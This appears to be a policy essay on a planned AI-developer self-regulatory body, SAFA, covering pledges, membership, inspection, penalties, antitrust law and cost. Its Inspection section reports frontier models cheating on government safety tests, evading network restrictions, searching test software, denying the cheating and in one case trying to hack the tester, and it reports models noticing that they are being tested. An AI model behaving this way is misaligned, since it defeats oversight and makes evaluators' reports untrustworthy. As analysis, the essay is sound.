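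The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns are a good reason to be cautious about the reviewers' grades for each company, which depend on their standards. They matter less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

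Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, all three want well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. When the institute published its index, none had promised to go first. Their proposals also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

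Olson's theory predicts this behaviour in a group small enough for each member to watch the others. A conditional promise is weaker than an unconditional one, but it still has some value, because if a joint body could show that every important developer was keeping a rule, each would lose its stated reason for breaking it. The retreat from individual pledges is therefore evidence against relying on them and an argument for a body like SAFA. However, a single important developer outside the body could give all the members an excuse to stop complying.

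Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company would slow down. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

Rivalry also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. An engineer on loan from a competitor would see unreleased models and training methods that cost billions of dollars to develop. SAFA would probably need permanent staff, as FINRA has, and would lose some of the peer pressure that comes from being judged by people who do the same job. Developers can still share some safety information, as the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to do in 2025, but a full account of how a safeguard failed may also reveal how the model works.

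### Coverage

The three companies planning SAFA received the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Most of the other companies already take part in some joint effort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for managing severe risks by December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six members, and six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed the White House accord.

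| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Planning SAFA | Published safety policy by December 2025 | Forum member | Signed White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Meta** | D+ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Z.ai (Zhipu AI)** | D− | No | No | No | No |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | No | No | No | No |
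| **xAI** | F | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **DeepSeek** | F | No | No | No | No |
| **Mistral** | F | No | No | No | No |

Researchers found the opposite pattern in Responsible Care, where companies that polluted more were more likely to join. A body of relatively careful developers would find it easier to agree on strict rules, but it would spend its time inspecting the companies that need inspection least. The grades probably exaggerate this pattern among AI developers, since a company that publishes more about its safety work gives reviewers more to reward. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

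Meta and xAI might join eventually, since both have published safety policies and signed the accord. But Quartz (2026) describes a split between companies that champion open-weight models, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk's companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which want stricter oversight of the most powerful systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects partly on principle. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports an interview in which he criticised companies that train advanced models without releasing them, and argued that if one AI system can hack computers, everybody should have one to defend theirs.

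Companies on that side of the argument may also prefer other standards. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports on a group with far more members than SAFA is likely to have at first. Competing standards can be useful while nobody knows which tests work best. But they also let a developer that dislikes one body's rules follow another's and still call itself responsible.

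An American industry body would have even less influence over Chinese developers, because it has little to offer them or withhold from them. Open-weight models from any country pose a separate problem. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to run on a personal computer, can't be recalled once people have copied it. A self-regulatory body could inspect such a model before release but could do little afterwards.

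How much these gaps matter depends on which models are dangerous. If the worst risks come from the most capable models, a body with three members could cover much of that risk, at least until other developers caught up. But if any model above a certain level of capability could help someone make a biological weapon, the least careful developer would determine the risk, and strict rules for the others would achieve much less.

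### Inspection

An INPO evaluator can recognise a badly run control room after years of working in good ones. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI, and the models can interfere with the tests. In July, Al Jazeera reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had caught every frontier model it examined trying to cheat. Models looked up answers online when the rules prohibited it, got around network restrictions and searched the testing software for clues. They rarely admitted to cheating when questioned. One model tried to hack the institute's systems but did no damage.

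Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one behavioural test. Inspectors therefore cannot assume that a model will act the same way in ordinary use, although the finding doesn't show that suspicion made this model behave better. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes it harder for inspectors to find out why a model did something.

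People can behave differently for inspectors too. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom presumably stayed awake in front of INPO's evaluators. But a reactor's pipes and valves don't behave differently because someone is inspecting them, and neither did the factory chimneys in Gujarat, where surprise measurements exposed the false reports. Surprise tests are harder to run on a model that can look for signs of a test in everything it reads.

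A self-regulatory body could still inspect how a company works. Anthropic's accidents began with a configuration mistake, and a visiting engineer could check whether a test environment has access to the internet. Inspectors could also find out who has the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which group inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the company's executives. It also wants OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overriding its safety advisory group. INPO has asked utilities similar questions about management since the 1980s.

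Reviewing only how a developer manages safety would repeat an early weakness of Responsible Care, whose outside reviewers at first checked only that a company had a safety management system. A developer could have secure test environments and a clear chain of command and still release a dangerous model because nobody knew how to recognise the danger. Inspections would also have to be much more frequent than INPO's. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so inspectors might need to be on site permanently, as the NRC's are at nuclear plants.

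### Penalties and the public backstop

A utility that left INPO would struggle to get insurance, and a broker expelled from FINRA has to stop dealing with the public. No licence or insurance policy requires an AI developer to join a self-regulatory body. The AI industry also has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of each other's accidents.

Lawsuits could eventually create some of this pressure. After the Hugging Face hack, an advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Duball reports that they accuse the company of breaking the state's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Nobody knows how the courts will rule, but if they hold developers liable for what their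 models do, insurers will want to know how carefully each developer tests its models, and could make membership of a safety body a condition of cover.

The federal government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, which showed that it can punish developers severely. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation called these improvised measures worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

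In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the threat of government action encourages strict self-regulation. The threat has this effect only if good enforcement by the industry makes the government less likely to intervene. If officials might suspend an AI model however well the industry polices itself, developers have less to gain from strict enforcement.

Congress has not made the government's response more predictable. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one of several competing frameworks and reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By the end of September, Congress was at an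 impasse. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the White House accord binding. For now, the government might do nothing or might take a developer's best product off the market, and neither developers nor SAFA can easily predict which.

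### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

Competition law (antitrust in the US) is a serious obstacle for AI developers. It was a smaller one for utilities because they seldom competed. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually condemn a "naked" agreement, in which rivals simply agree to charge more or produce less, without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", considering whether the companies have market power and whether the agreement actually harms competition.

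The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp applies this distinction to AI in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He thinks a naked agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because companies that exist to make money would slow down by the most profitable amount, which may not be the safest. One case he cites ended in a 1969 settlement with American carmakers, which the Justice Department had accused of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce smog. Such an agreement would have made the public less safe.

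Hovenkamp is more hopeful about properly run standards bodies. The United States already has about 600 such bodies, and courts usually defer to the experts who write the standards. In a leading case about commercial refrigerators, a manufacturer whose design had failed a private standard lost because it could not show discrimination or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Members may even agree not to use or sell a product that the body has identified as unsafe.

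By this reasoning, most of what SAFA plans to do would probably be legal. Developers could agree on how to test a model, what to report after an accident and who is qualified to audit them. They could probably also agree not to release a model that fails a reasonable safety test. But an agreement to release only one new model a year, or to stop training larger ones, would look much more like a naked restriction. The line between safety standards and naked restrictions is not always clear, because a test that every new model fails would have the same effect as a pause.

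Standards bodies break the law when members use them to exclude competitors. In the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a vote at a fire safety association to keep plastic pipes out of its code. In *Hydrolevel*, a competitor's representatives helped produce an engineering society's false safety warning about a small company's device, and the court held the society itself liable. SAFA could therefore face lawsuits if its founders, without a good safety reason, wrote rules that open-weight developers could not meet.

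The developers want more freedom than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies do have a real legal problem, because they say they would pause only if their rivals did too, and a private agreement to do so is what antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

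US antitrust officials have not been sympathetic to cooperation among AI companies. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warning AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

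Most specialists seem to oppose an exemption too. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on the question. The most common answer was that developers need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. The Chamber is a business lobby that picked the experts and did not say how many gave each answer, so this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

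One of these experts warned that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may prevent agencies from weighing the safety benefits of a slowdown against the harm to competition. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering was dangerous, and the court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Guidance could reassure companies writing a common test, but it might not protect an agreement to pause. For that protection, companies would probably need legislation from Congress or a government order.

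### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

"Moat-digging" is business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors out. The accusation is a version of the theory of raising rivals' costs. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that companies need some way to hold safety talks.

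The charge is most convincing for a coordinated slowdown. If every developer stopped training more powerful models, the current leaders would stay ahead and could keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. They might sincerely believe that a pause would make the world safer and still profit from it. A pause that bound only the leaders would instead allow their competitors to catch up.

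SAFA's current plans fit the accusation of raising rivals' costs less well. The companies creating it would bear most of the early costs, because few others would face its first evaluations. SAFA could raise rivals' costs later if it widened its definition of a frontier model, or if government agencies and large customers began to buy only from companies that met its standards.

Meta's criticism also serves its interests. It has spent heavily on open-weight models and would benefit if safety rules stayed light. Fortune quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who pointed to incidents involving Meta's models and asked what made the company think anybody could control more powerful ones.

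Outsiders will be able to judge the charge better once SAFA publishes its rules. A rule that test environments stay off the internet would cost a small developer little and has an obvious purpose, but a rule that developers monitor every conversation with a model would exclude open-weight developers, so SAFA would have to explain why no other safeguard would do. It would also matter whether the excluded developers could vote on the rule or appeal to someone who does not work for a competitor.

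### Whether money is the obstacle

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). FINRA expects operating expenses of $1.224 billion for the year, about 0.17 per cent of $740 billion.

INPO almost certainly costs far less than FINRA, since it evaluates fewer than a hundred reactors and borrows many of its inspectors. Even at a generous guess of $200 million a year, the four companies' planned investment would match its budget in about two and a half hours. Alphabet is the only one of the four among SAFA's planners, but 0.6 per cent of its planned investment could pay for a body the size of FINRA.

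SAFA would not need to be nearly that large at first. Thomas estimated that a staff of 100 well-paid engineers would cost about $100 million a year. After the July hack, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for $100 million worth of computing power just to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Delaying a model's release could cost a developer much more than its dues. Suppose a company has $100 billion of computing equipment that loses a fifth of its value each year. If a safety rule left all of it idle for two months, the company would lose about $3.3 billion, nearly three times what FINRA spends in a year. The direct loss would be smaller if, as is likely, the company used most of the equipment for other work, but it might lose customers to a competitor that released its model on time. Developers can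 easily afford the inspectors, but are much less certain to accept an inspector's decision to hold back a model while a rival outside the body releases its own.
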